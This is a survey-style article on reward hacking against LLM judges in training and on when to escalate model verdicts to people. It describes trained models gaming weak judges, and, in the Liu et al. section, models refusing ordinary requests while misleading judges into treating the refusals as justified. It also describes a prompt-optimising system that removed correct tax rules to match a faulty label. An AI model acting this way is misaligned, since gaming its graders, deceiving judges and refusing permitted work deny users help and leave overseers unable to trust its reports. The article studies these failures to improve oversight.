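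In one of the 12 pairings, the smaller model trained for 150 steps against a judge with 3 billion parameters. On 200 held-out problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Against the weakest judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy ended at its starting level.

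Even that larger judge accepted some elementary mistakes. In a problem about three people drawing pictures, the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The judge still gave the answer a high score, perhaps because it was fluent and every earlier step was right.

Wang also ran a control in which the reward depended on whether the answer was actually correct. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges were the obstacle for that model. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence about them. Its drop to 0.25 is stronger evidence, since nothing like it happened in the control.

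These were very weak models by the standards of late 2026. Each judge gave a one-word verdict without working through the problem, and Wang ran only two to four repetitions per pairing. Better judges do help, as training fooled the larger judge less within each of three model families. But size was a poor guide across families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters came to accept anywhere from 37% to 85% of the kinds of wrong answers they had initially rejected.

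### Stronger judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to current practice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judging its answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models then checked the judge's verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which an answer had just started to earn credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel members rejected.

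With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of rejected credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, most of the credits were for things the model's answers did not contain. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the stronger judge, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

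The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they read in something the answer had not stated, or when a passage was only roughly on topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault it calls vacuous credit, in which a judge gives a high score to generic safety advice or an empty assurance even though the required content is missing altogether.

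A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including a particular piece of information, which a longer answer is more likely to do. Judges may not notice when an answer is too long. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations, and the model recognised 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long.

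Developers can watch for such problems by having a second, stronger judge score some of the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and treats a widening gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of reward hacking. It acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth, and this check misses reward hacking that fools both judges.

That happened in an experiment at Meta. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained other models against those judges, and then used GPT-OSS-120B to score the results. Models trained against small judges that gave a score straight away eventually earned almost the maximum reward, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell, a pattern that a second judge can detect.

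Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, which seemed to solve the problem until the researchers read the trained models' outputs. The scores GPT-OSS-120B gave these models had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but the models were refusing ordinary requests and misleading the judge into treating the refusals as justified. One model used this strategy in all 100 of the outputs the researchers inspected. Rewriting the judge's instructions to counter it did not help.

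The reasoning judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, so they unsurprisingly shared its weaknesses. However, the deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had trained scored 89.6%. It came slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The other two models they trained scored much lower, so whether a model learns a strategy that also fools other judges may depend on the starting model.

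On a fixed test where 100 means perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a judge that used a rubric but did not reason scored 89.7. Yet models trained against them behaved quite differently. The test measured the judges on existing answers, whereas training pushes a model toward new answers that score highly, including ones the judge has never assessed.

### Self-improving agents

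The same problem can arise even when a model's parameters don't change. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems that improve their own prompts. One model rewrites an AI agent's prompt, a judge scores the agent's work, and the system keeps the new prompt if the score improves. The agents reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance or rated the quality of software.

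Wahi also used the procedure to improve a judge of software quality. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge's ratings exactly matched those of senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement with the labels was 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 directories outside the tuning set. The 80% was therefore a poor guide to how the judge would do elsewhere, though some of its apparent mistakes may be faults in the labels. People labelled only the first 15 directories, and a model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers labelled the rest.

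Rewriting the judge's rubric four times did not improve exact agreement. Agreement improved only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score instead of after. Wahi presents this as a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, but agreement was already 46.3% with the original rubric. The improvement over that is three directories out of 54, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

The individual failures are stronger evidence. In one case, a new prompt put terms the judge scored highly into every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts. In another, a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the system deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions so that its output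 would match the label.

An early version of the system replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the software filled in every score as 3 out of 5. This was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, so the system chose the broken prompt as the best one. A person found the error while checking the results.

Wahi concludes that a judge model should advise, and that fixed checks should be able to overrule it. In the resulting system, software rejects a change if it breaks the output format, adds too many examples, or tells the agent to look for files it should not use, and undoes a change if the pass rate falls afterwards. Each test set includes a case that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Over about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes.

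Such checks work well for faults that a developer can define in advance, but they are less useful when a judge has the wrong priorities. One contract contained a stray semicolon and an unlawful 36-month term with automatic renewal. The agent reported the term as the main violation, and the judge failed the agent for not choosing the semicolon. A human expert saw at once that the agent was right, but Wahi has no mechanical rule that would reliably catch this kind of mistake.

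### Why developers still use model judges

Liu and colleagues trained models for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 answers to score at each step, or more than 1.2 million answers in a full run. At one minute per answer, one person would need over 20,000 hours to score them, about ten years of full-time work. The whole run, including the judging, took about 120 hours. The reasoning judges used as many processors as the training itself, but people could not have scored that many answers in that time.

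Costs also vary widely between judges. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade three research systems, Gemini 3 Flash cost five to six times less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the systems in the same order, but the two judges disagreed about whether the gap between the top two systems was more than chance. Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers still use weak judges in training partly because they cost less.

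The speed of model judges matters most when the standard changes. If a company wants its model to stop giving evasive refusals, it can rewrite a principle and have a judge relabel the data, whereas with RLHF it would have to collect new human preferences. A written principle is also easier to examine than tens of thousands of private labels. Anthropic's experience with evasive answers shows that human labels, too, can contain a systematic fault that nobody notices until a model has learned it.

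Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. A judge can apply the same rubric to every answer without getting tired, but its verdict may depend on the order of the options or change when it sees the same answer again. In a test of accuracy on university chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge agreed with human graders on 78.0% of criteria, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on human grades reached 86.8%, so human labels from the task itself can still help more than a newer judge.

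The evidence for model judges is strongest when they are accurate and training stops before the model has learned much about their weaknesses. Even with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical model in Mahmoud and colleagues' run improved for the first 200 steps. The judge's scores kept rising after that, so they couldn't be used to tell when to stop training.

### What fresh human labels could detect

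Labels collected before training show how well the judge handles the answers that the model gave then. To learn whether the judge is still right, people need to label answers from the current version. A modest number can reveal a serious failure. If a judge accepts a share $J$ of answers and only a share $A$ are correct, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{J}.$$

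In Wang's example, the minimum share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 42% before training to 73% after it. If people labelled 50 accepted answers before training and 50 after, they could expect to find at least 21 wrong answers in the first set and 36 in the second. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and anyone who can do school arithmetic could label both sets in an afternoon.

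The problems that human labels reveal depend on what people are asked to do. If they check individual criteria, they can find credit given for missing content, which was the main problem with GPT-4o-mini. If they compare whole answers from the old and new versions without seeing the rubric, they can find that the new ones are longer and less accurate even though the rubric score has risen. Reading complete outputs can also expose a strategy that fools every available judge, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

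People should also label the kind of answer that users will receive. During training, a model usually picks its words with some randomness so that it can explore different answers. In Wang's example, the accuracy of these exploratory answers rose from 24% to 39% in the first 40 steps, mostly because the model had become less random. Its most likely answers to new problems did not improve, so labels on the exploratory answers alone would have given a false impression of progress.

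Developers might be able to use an automatic signal to decide when to inspect training themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time real progress ended, and calculating it required no other judge. But the method assumes the rubric is sound, so it cannot show that an important criterion is missing.

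Human labels also have limits. Wang cites earlier studies in which reinforcement learning made answers more convincing without making them more correct, and a hurried reader may miss the same faults as a model judge. Small samples also cannot detect slow changes. If the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 20% to 25%, people would have to check about 1,100 credits before the change and 1,100 after it for an 80% chance of detecting it. Fewer checks might be enough if they could choose the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

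## Which cases should be sent to a person?

People help most by deciding the cases where they are much more likely than the model to be right. Confidence scores and disagreements between judges can identify many of these cases with much less work than checking every case. But these signals miss errors that all the judges share. Some disputes also need a person with the authority to decide, rather than a more accurate judge.

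### When a human decision is worth its cost

Suppose that a model's answer to a case is wrong with probability $p$, that a person's answer would be wrong with probability $q$, that a wrong answer costs $L$, and that a human decision costs $c$. Accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of $pL$. Escalating has an expected cost of $c + qL$, since someone has to pay for the decision and the person may still get it wrong. Escalation is therefore cheaper when $pL > c + qL$, or

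$$p - q > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a wrong answer about food benefits does 100 dollars of harm, a caseworker's decision costs 4 dollars, and caseworkers are wrong 5% of the time, then $c/L$ is 0.04 and the threshold is $p = 0.09$. Suppose the model has answered 1,000 questions, with a 40% chance of being wrong on each of 100 of them and a 3% chance on each of the other 900.

| Policy | Expected wrong answers | Cost of errors | Cost of decisions | Total (dollars) |
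|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 67 | 6,700 | 0 | 6,700 |
| Escalate every answer | 50 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Escalate the 100 doubtful answers | 32 | 3,200 | 400 | 3,600 |

Escalating every answer would cost more than using no people. It would also leave more errors than escalating only the doubtful answers, because caseworkers would get 45 of the other 900 wrong, compared with 27 for the model.

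The threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer costs a family 400 dollars, it falls to 0.06. It also depends on $q$, and cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If the model has a 40% chance of being wrong and a caseworker has a 38% chance, sending the case to the caseworker reduces the chance of error by only two percentage points and costs more than it saves.

Some systems learn the difference between $p$ and $q$ from past cases, an approach called learning to defer. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work from 2018 and 2020 in which developers train a classifier to answer and a second component, the rejector, to hand whole cases to a person. The training data include people's decisions as well as the correct answers, so the rejector can learn not to hand over cases that people would also get wrong. Few organisations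 have such records for every kind of question, and the records go out of date when the model or the staff change. Simpler designs estimate only $p$ and assume that the person, or a stronger model, will do better.

### Signals of a likely error

Nobody can observe $p$ for a single case, so a system has to use a proxy signal. A signal is calibrated if it matches the real error rate, so that about 90% of verdicts with 90% confidence are right. A fixed threshold such as 0.09 requires calibration, but a team that can review 50 cases a day needs only a signal that ranks the likely errors first. Researchers measure ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5.

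The easiest signal to get is the model's own confidence. A developer can read off the probability the model gives to its chosen label, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tried both with GPT-4-turbo as a judge of chatbot answers. The model agreed with the majority of human annotators on 72.4% of comparisons, but its confidence was off by an average of 22 percentage points with both methods. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones, was 0.64 for the probabilities and 0.55 for the stated numbers, where 0.5 is chance. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91 on three benchmarks. But the paper also tested three other judges on spotting made-up claims in general responses without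 a reference text. They matched the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, while reporting average confidence of 91% to 96%.

A developer can also ask a judge model the same question several times and use the share of runs that give the most common verdict as a measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues varied the runs by showing the model a few choices made by a different human annotator each time, then averaged the resulting probabilities. This cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 22 points to under 10 and raised its AUROC to 0.72. Most of the improvement in calibration remained when they gave the examples random labels, so varying the prompt seems to have mattered more than imitating particular people. Swapping the order of two answers also helps. In Li and colleagues' tests, averaging over both orders raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91, and more than half of the verdicts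 it reversed after a swap had confidence of at least 0.9. But repetition cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as applying the 20-hour requirement to work-study students.

With several different judges, the signal can be the share of judges in the minority or, for numerical scores, the standard deviation. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes a panel in which each judge specialises in one set of rules, such as data protection or accessibility, and a person decides whenever the scores spread beyond a set limit. Dussert leaves testing this signal to future work. In a trial on 49 annotated cases, four small models matched the annotations only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered the match rate by up to 25 points. A panel of such judges is likely to disagree often, even on clear cases, because one of them is weak.

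Judges may also reach the same verdict for different reasons. One might find that the student qualifies for food benefits because of her work-study award, and another because it wrongly assumes she has a young child. A vote would count this as agreement. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) compares the reasons by converting each judge's written explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the similarity of every pair. This measure is crude because two explanations that discuss the same facts can look alike even if one denies what the other asserts. Different reasons can also be a good sign, since a conclusion supported by two sound arguments is safer than one supported by a single argument.

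### Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Jung and colleagues let a judge decide only when its confidence passes a threshold $\lambda$, and they choose $\lambda$ so that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. They begin with a few hundred cases that people have already judged. Starting from a very strict threshold, they count how often the judge's confident verdicts differ from the human majority and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate. They then relax the threshold step by step for as long as the limit stays below $\alpha$.

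The limit guards against a lucky sample. Suppose 200 of the labelled cases pass a threshold and the target is at most 10% disagreement. Twenty disagreements would be exactly 10% of the sample, but the true rate could easily be higher. To be 90% sure of meeting the target, the developer can allow at most 14 disagreements.

The full system starts with a cheap judge and moves to stronger ones when the judge's confidence is too low. If even the strongest judge's confidence is too low, the system gives no verdict. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, it gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo, with a confidence threshold chosen from the observed agreement rate without allowing for chance, covered 57.7% of cases but met the target less than half the time. On chatbot conversations, with a target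 of 85%, the system covered 63.2% of cases. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only about 78% of these conversations when it judged every case.

People would have to decide the other 37% of the conversations, which they would also find harder. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements per case, an average of 90.2% of people chose the majority answer in cases the system had judged, but only 81.5% in cases it had declined. By that measure, one person disagrees with the majority in 18.5% of the declined cases. With $q$ at 0.185 and the costs used above, escalating to a single annotator would be worthwhile only if the model's chance of error exceeded 0.225.

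The guarantee is for average agreement with a majority across all accepted cases, and the majority can be wrong. It also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. It held when the labelled and test answers came from different chatbots, but a developer who used such a threshold in training would still need fresh labels as the model changed.

### Trying a stronger model first

A doubtful case can go to a stronger model before it goes to a person. Li and colleagues used JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, against about 12 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. When JEV's confidence was below a threshold, GPT-6 judged the case from scratch. GPT-6's error rate therefore replaces $q$, and the results on 4,850 items with known labels show how the value of escalation depends on JEV's confidence.

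| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV right (%) | GPT-6 right (%) | Gain from escalating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 7.3 |
| Below 0.6 only | 214 | 55.1 | 69.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.9 or higher | 3,744 | 94.7 | 94.4 | −0.3 |

If escalating a verdict costs 4% as much as an error, it is worthwhile on average for all verdicts below 0.9. If it costs 10% as much, it is worthwhile for those below 0.6, but not for the whole group below 0.9. Escalating the confident verdicts would gain nothing.

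Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs of answers, then tested it on 1,610 new pairs. JEV sent 31.5% of these to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs it had judged wrongly. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. Most of these pairs were fairly easy. On 270 harder pairs, which tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, JEV sent 65% to GPT-6, and the combination scored 92.2%, compared with 93.0% for GPT-6 alone.

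They then ran the procedure live on two new collections of difficult questions, using 100 labelled pairs to set a threshold for each (0.95 and 0.99). The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but JEV had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. A person in GPT-6's place would have had to decide all of those.

A threshold that works for one kind of question may thus be far too lax for another, and a small sample can make it look safer than it is. Li and colleagues were willing to accept accuracy up to two points below GPT-6's. When they used about 100 labels to pick the cheapest threshold whose measured loss was within that margin, the risk of losing more than two points was about 45%. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within the margin, the risk fell to about 5%. They set a limit on lost accuracy rather than assigning a cost to each error. They note that if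 the costs were known, the threshold would follow from the cost of a wrong verdict relative to the cost of escalating, as in the rule above.

JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. When its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs (17%), compared with 7 of 136 pairs (5%) in which both answers were written in the same style. A system that treated this confidence as the probability of being right would put $p$ between 5% and 10% for both groups.

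### Sending one part of a case

Tan and colleagues consider a case that divides into several parts, each of which a model has already scored. They ask which parts a person should judge as well, if there is time for only a few. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking about part $j$ is

$$V_j = \beta_j^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(H_{j,\perp}).$$

Here $H_{j,\perp}$ is what is left of the human judgement on that part after predicting it from the model's scores. The variance measures how much this remainder differs from case to case, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly it affects the final decision. A person should therefore review the parts that strongly affect the decision and where the model's scores predict human judgement poorly.

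A large gap between the model's ratings and people's does not by itself meet this test. If a model rates the clarity of every paper two points higher than reviewers do, subtracting two corrects the ratings without asking a reviewer. But if it gives every paper the same score for soundness while reviewers' scores vary widely, only a reviewer can tell the papers apart.

The researchers tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided a review into ten aspects and tried to predict the average score reviewers gave each paper, on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini's own overall scores were off by 1.87 points on average. A statistical model that used its scores for the ten aspects was off by 0.70, and one that used human judgements of all ten was off by 0.481. Adding human judgements of three aspects to the AI scores reduced the error to 0.475. Those three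 aspects, the same for every paper, were whether the evidence supports the claims, how original the work is and how significant it is. Choosing the aspects on which the model and reviewers seemed likely to disagree most gave worse predictions, with errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger when people judged two aspects.

In this experiment, an LLM extracted the judgements from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered just three questions. The reviewers had read the whole paper and had also given the scores that the researchers were trying to predict. In a stricter test, the judgements came from one reviewer and the target was the average score from the others. Three aspects still provided 88.7% to 94.5% of the improvement that all ten could offer over the AI scores alone. Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer has to read a paper before judging any part of it. The saving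 would be greater where a person can judge one part from a short passage, such as a single condition in an award letter.

### Choosing which training labels people check

Training data offer a similar choice, because a developer may have many thousands of pairs of answers and money for people to compare only a few. RLTHF, a method from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, starts by having an LLM choose the better answer in every pair. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, then train a reward model on these choices and use it to score the same answers. If the LLM preferred answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$, the margin is

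$$\Delta = r(y_c) - r(y_r).$$

The method keeps choices with a large positive margin, which fit the general pattern of the LLM's preferences, and reverses those with a strongly negative margin, which contradict it, without human review. People label pairs from the uncertain region in between, the reward model trains again on the improved data, and the cycle repeats. On two public datasets, the labels became as accurate as full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on these labels did better than models trained on the full human labels, which Xu and colleagues credit to the way the method selects its data.

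The method relies on the LLM being right about the easy pairs. If the LLM consistently favoured longer answers, the reward model would learn to do the same, and the mistaken choices would have large positive margins, so they wouldn't be sent to a person. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing the user a few of the pairs with large margins at the start, fewer than one in 1,000 of the dataset. Such a small sample could expose badly wrong instructions, but it could easily miss a bias that affects only some pairs.

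A human label can also improve decisions on cases that no person sees. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that searches its human-labelled pairs for ones similar to a new pair and shows them to several LLMs as examples before they judge the new one. If one human decision settles $m$ similar cases, its cost is divided among them, and the rule becomes $p - q > c/(mL)$. With the original costs and ten similar cases, the threshold for $p$ falls from 0.09 to 0.054. A mistake in that decision also carries over to the similar cases, so a decision that will serve as a precedent deserves more care than one that affects a single answer.

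### Errors that no judge disputes

Suppose two judge models assess 1,000 answers and agree on 900, but make the same mistake on 45 of those. People who check only the 100 disputed answers will find none of these 45 mistakes. If they instead check 100 of the agreed answers at random, and recognise every error they see, they will find five on average, with less than a 1% chance of finding none.

The cost rule alone would not justify checking the agreed answers, because their error rate is 45 in 900, or 5%, the same as the caseworkers' own. The audit is still useful because it provides evidence about the answers that nobody checked. Five errors in a sample of 100 suggest that the true rate is between about 2% and 11%. If the five errors share a cause, such as a false rule about work-study, correcting the rubric could fix the other 40 and prevent more in future.

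Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also distort evaluation, because a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. The judges in the study generally overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

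Judges that work quite differently can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. On JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections of rated essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, the LLM judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many of the errors. Passing JEV's doubtful cases to an LLM judge saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

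Li and colleagues had more success with the same first judge, JEV. On their hardest benchmark, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. A model can work out the answers to those questions, and GPT-6 is better at it than JEV. The quality of an essay is harder to work out, and a stronger model may only apply the same reading of the rubric more carefully. Escalating from one model to another is therefore more promising for disputes about code than for disputes about writing.

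Even in Li and colleagues' data, confident agreement did not guarantee that the judges were right. On the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1, JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two, and by the benchmarks' labels both were wrong on about 50. Some of those labels were mistaken. When a person checked 26 factual answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong, the evidence did not support the label for 24 of them. Checking cases where the judges agree can therefore reveal errors in the benchmark labels as well as in the judgements.

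A second judge is more useful if it looks at different evidence. In *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026), a plain LLM judge missed 44% of the safety violations that a fuller check of AI agents' recorded actions detected. A second judge with the same limited view might well have missed them too. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli et al., 2026) applies the idea to a chatbot for users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers. An ordered list of 28 rules assigns a cause to each poor answer, such as a gap in the documentation or a failed search. An AI agent then searches the documentation itself and may dispute the cause, and experts review the disputed or uncertain cases. After the researchers used experts' explanations to revise the system, its diagnoses matched those of a three-expert panel in 123 of 150 cases, up from 108. Only a check that includes undisputed cases can show in how many of the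 other 27 the rules and the agent agreed.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

The cost rule assumes that an answer can be wrong. Two moderators might disagree about whether a social media post uses a slur or quotes someone else's, and more context could settle the question. They might instead agree that the post quotes a slur but disagree about whether to allow quotations. In that case, there is no $q$ to estimate until someone with authority over the rules decides whether to allow them, as with the states' discretion over what counts as anticipating work.

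Wawer and Chudziak try to separate these situations by comparing judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. If judges describe a case in similar terms but reach different verdicts, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, so the case should go to a person. If both the reasons and the verdicts differ, the judges may have understood the case differently, and the system should first look for more context. They tested this on 600 social media comments, using five copies of one model, each told to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. They compared the results with how much human annotators had disagreed about each comment.

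| Verdicts | Reasons | Default action | Comments | Human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Similar | Accept | 24 | 0.638 |
| Agree | Different | Accept and keep the explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Disagree | Different | Seek context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Disagree | Similar | Escalate | 76 | 0.782 |

People disagreed much more about the comments that divided the models. But human disagreement was almost the same across the two groups of disputed comments, which gives little support for treating them differently. The comments that the system would accept most readily, where the models agreed on both verdict and reasons, numbered only 24, but people disagreed about them much more than about those where the models agreed for different reasons. The models were also told to take different perspectives, so some of their disagreement came from the design. The method was right about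 40% of the time in identifying the comments that people disputed most, compared with 33% for random selection.

Comparing explanations is therefore not yet a reliable way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart. Human disagreement is a more direct sign, but it too can have several causes. Rao and Callison-Burch's study counts a departure from the raters' rounded average as an error. On the collections where several people had rated each item, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Another rater would add one more opinion to that average but could not show which reading of the rubric should apply. The people who own the rubric can settle that by rewriting it.

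A designer can also reserve some questions for people in advance, whatever the signals show. Under Wawer and Chudziak's rules, a person reviews high-risk cases and cases where the law requires human review, even when all the models agree. Tan and colleagues recommend always asking a person about ethics, safety, privacy and legal compliance. Their rule never selected ethics as a question for a reviewer, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it and the human judgements hardly varied. Always including ethics took one extra question per paper and changed the average prediction error by less than 0.01 points.

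## How can a long answer be reduced to a point that a person can decide?

A person who receives an escalated case may not be able to judge it. A caseworker who receives a reply of 40 statements has to find the doubtful one before she can decide anything, and a programmer may read a long piece of code for an hour without noticing its bug. Models can do much of this searching. A model can write a critique that points to a possible flaw, or two models can debate until their disagreement narrows to something small enough for a person to check. Critiques have helped people find many more flaws, and debate has also helped, but less consistently.

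### Critiques that tell a reader where to look

A critique points out a fault, so the reader only has to confirm it, which is easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues used problems with logical constraints, like those that Claude Haiku 4.5 revised well. A critique named one constraint that the answer broke, and a reader could confirm this without checking the others.

The main experiment used summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Readers who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers who worked alone. Some summaries contained flaws that their human writers had planted to mislead, and readers with critiques found these 50% more often too. Most of the flaws that assisted readers reported came directly from the model, and these alone were about as numerous as all the flaws unassisted readers found. Assisted readers therefore added only about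 half as many flaws of their own. This is partly because the model had already named flaws they would have spotted, but they may also have searched less once they had a list.

An answer may still be wrong when a critic reports no flaws. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could name the flaw. They found no clear sign that the ability to name flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them as models grew, so a model may detect a problem without describing it. A system could ask for both a critique and an estimate of how likely the answer is to be flawed, then send a person any answer that is rated likely to be flawed but has no convincing critique.

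OpenAI later applied the method to programming. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained with RLHF to criticise code. People who rate critiques may not know where the bugs are, so contractors first planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and recorded them, which put them in a good position to rate critiques of the altered code. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

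One critique concerned a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder. A programmer can confirm this in seconds but could easily miss it when reading the code.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

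The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT selected which answers to review again, and its critiques directed reviewers to possible faults, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the difference.

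### The cost of invented flaws

CriticGPT reported non-existent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more comments were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the number of comments, but they did not know what number would help annotators most.

The right number of critiques to show a person depends on how well they can reject false ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error. A critic identifies the error in 16 of them and invents one in 24 of the 80 correct answers. Someone who accepts every critique will fix 16 answers and spoil 24. Someone who judges 90% of the critiques correctly will fix about 14 and spoil about two, but will have to check 40 alleged errors.

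Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique improved it mainly by removing false claims. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. However, the pieces of code were short, and the study did not cover bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to and explain.

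*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critique helps a judge that is itself a model. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the judge was more accurate with the critic than with only the solver's defence, and the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

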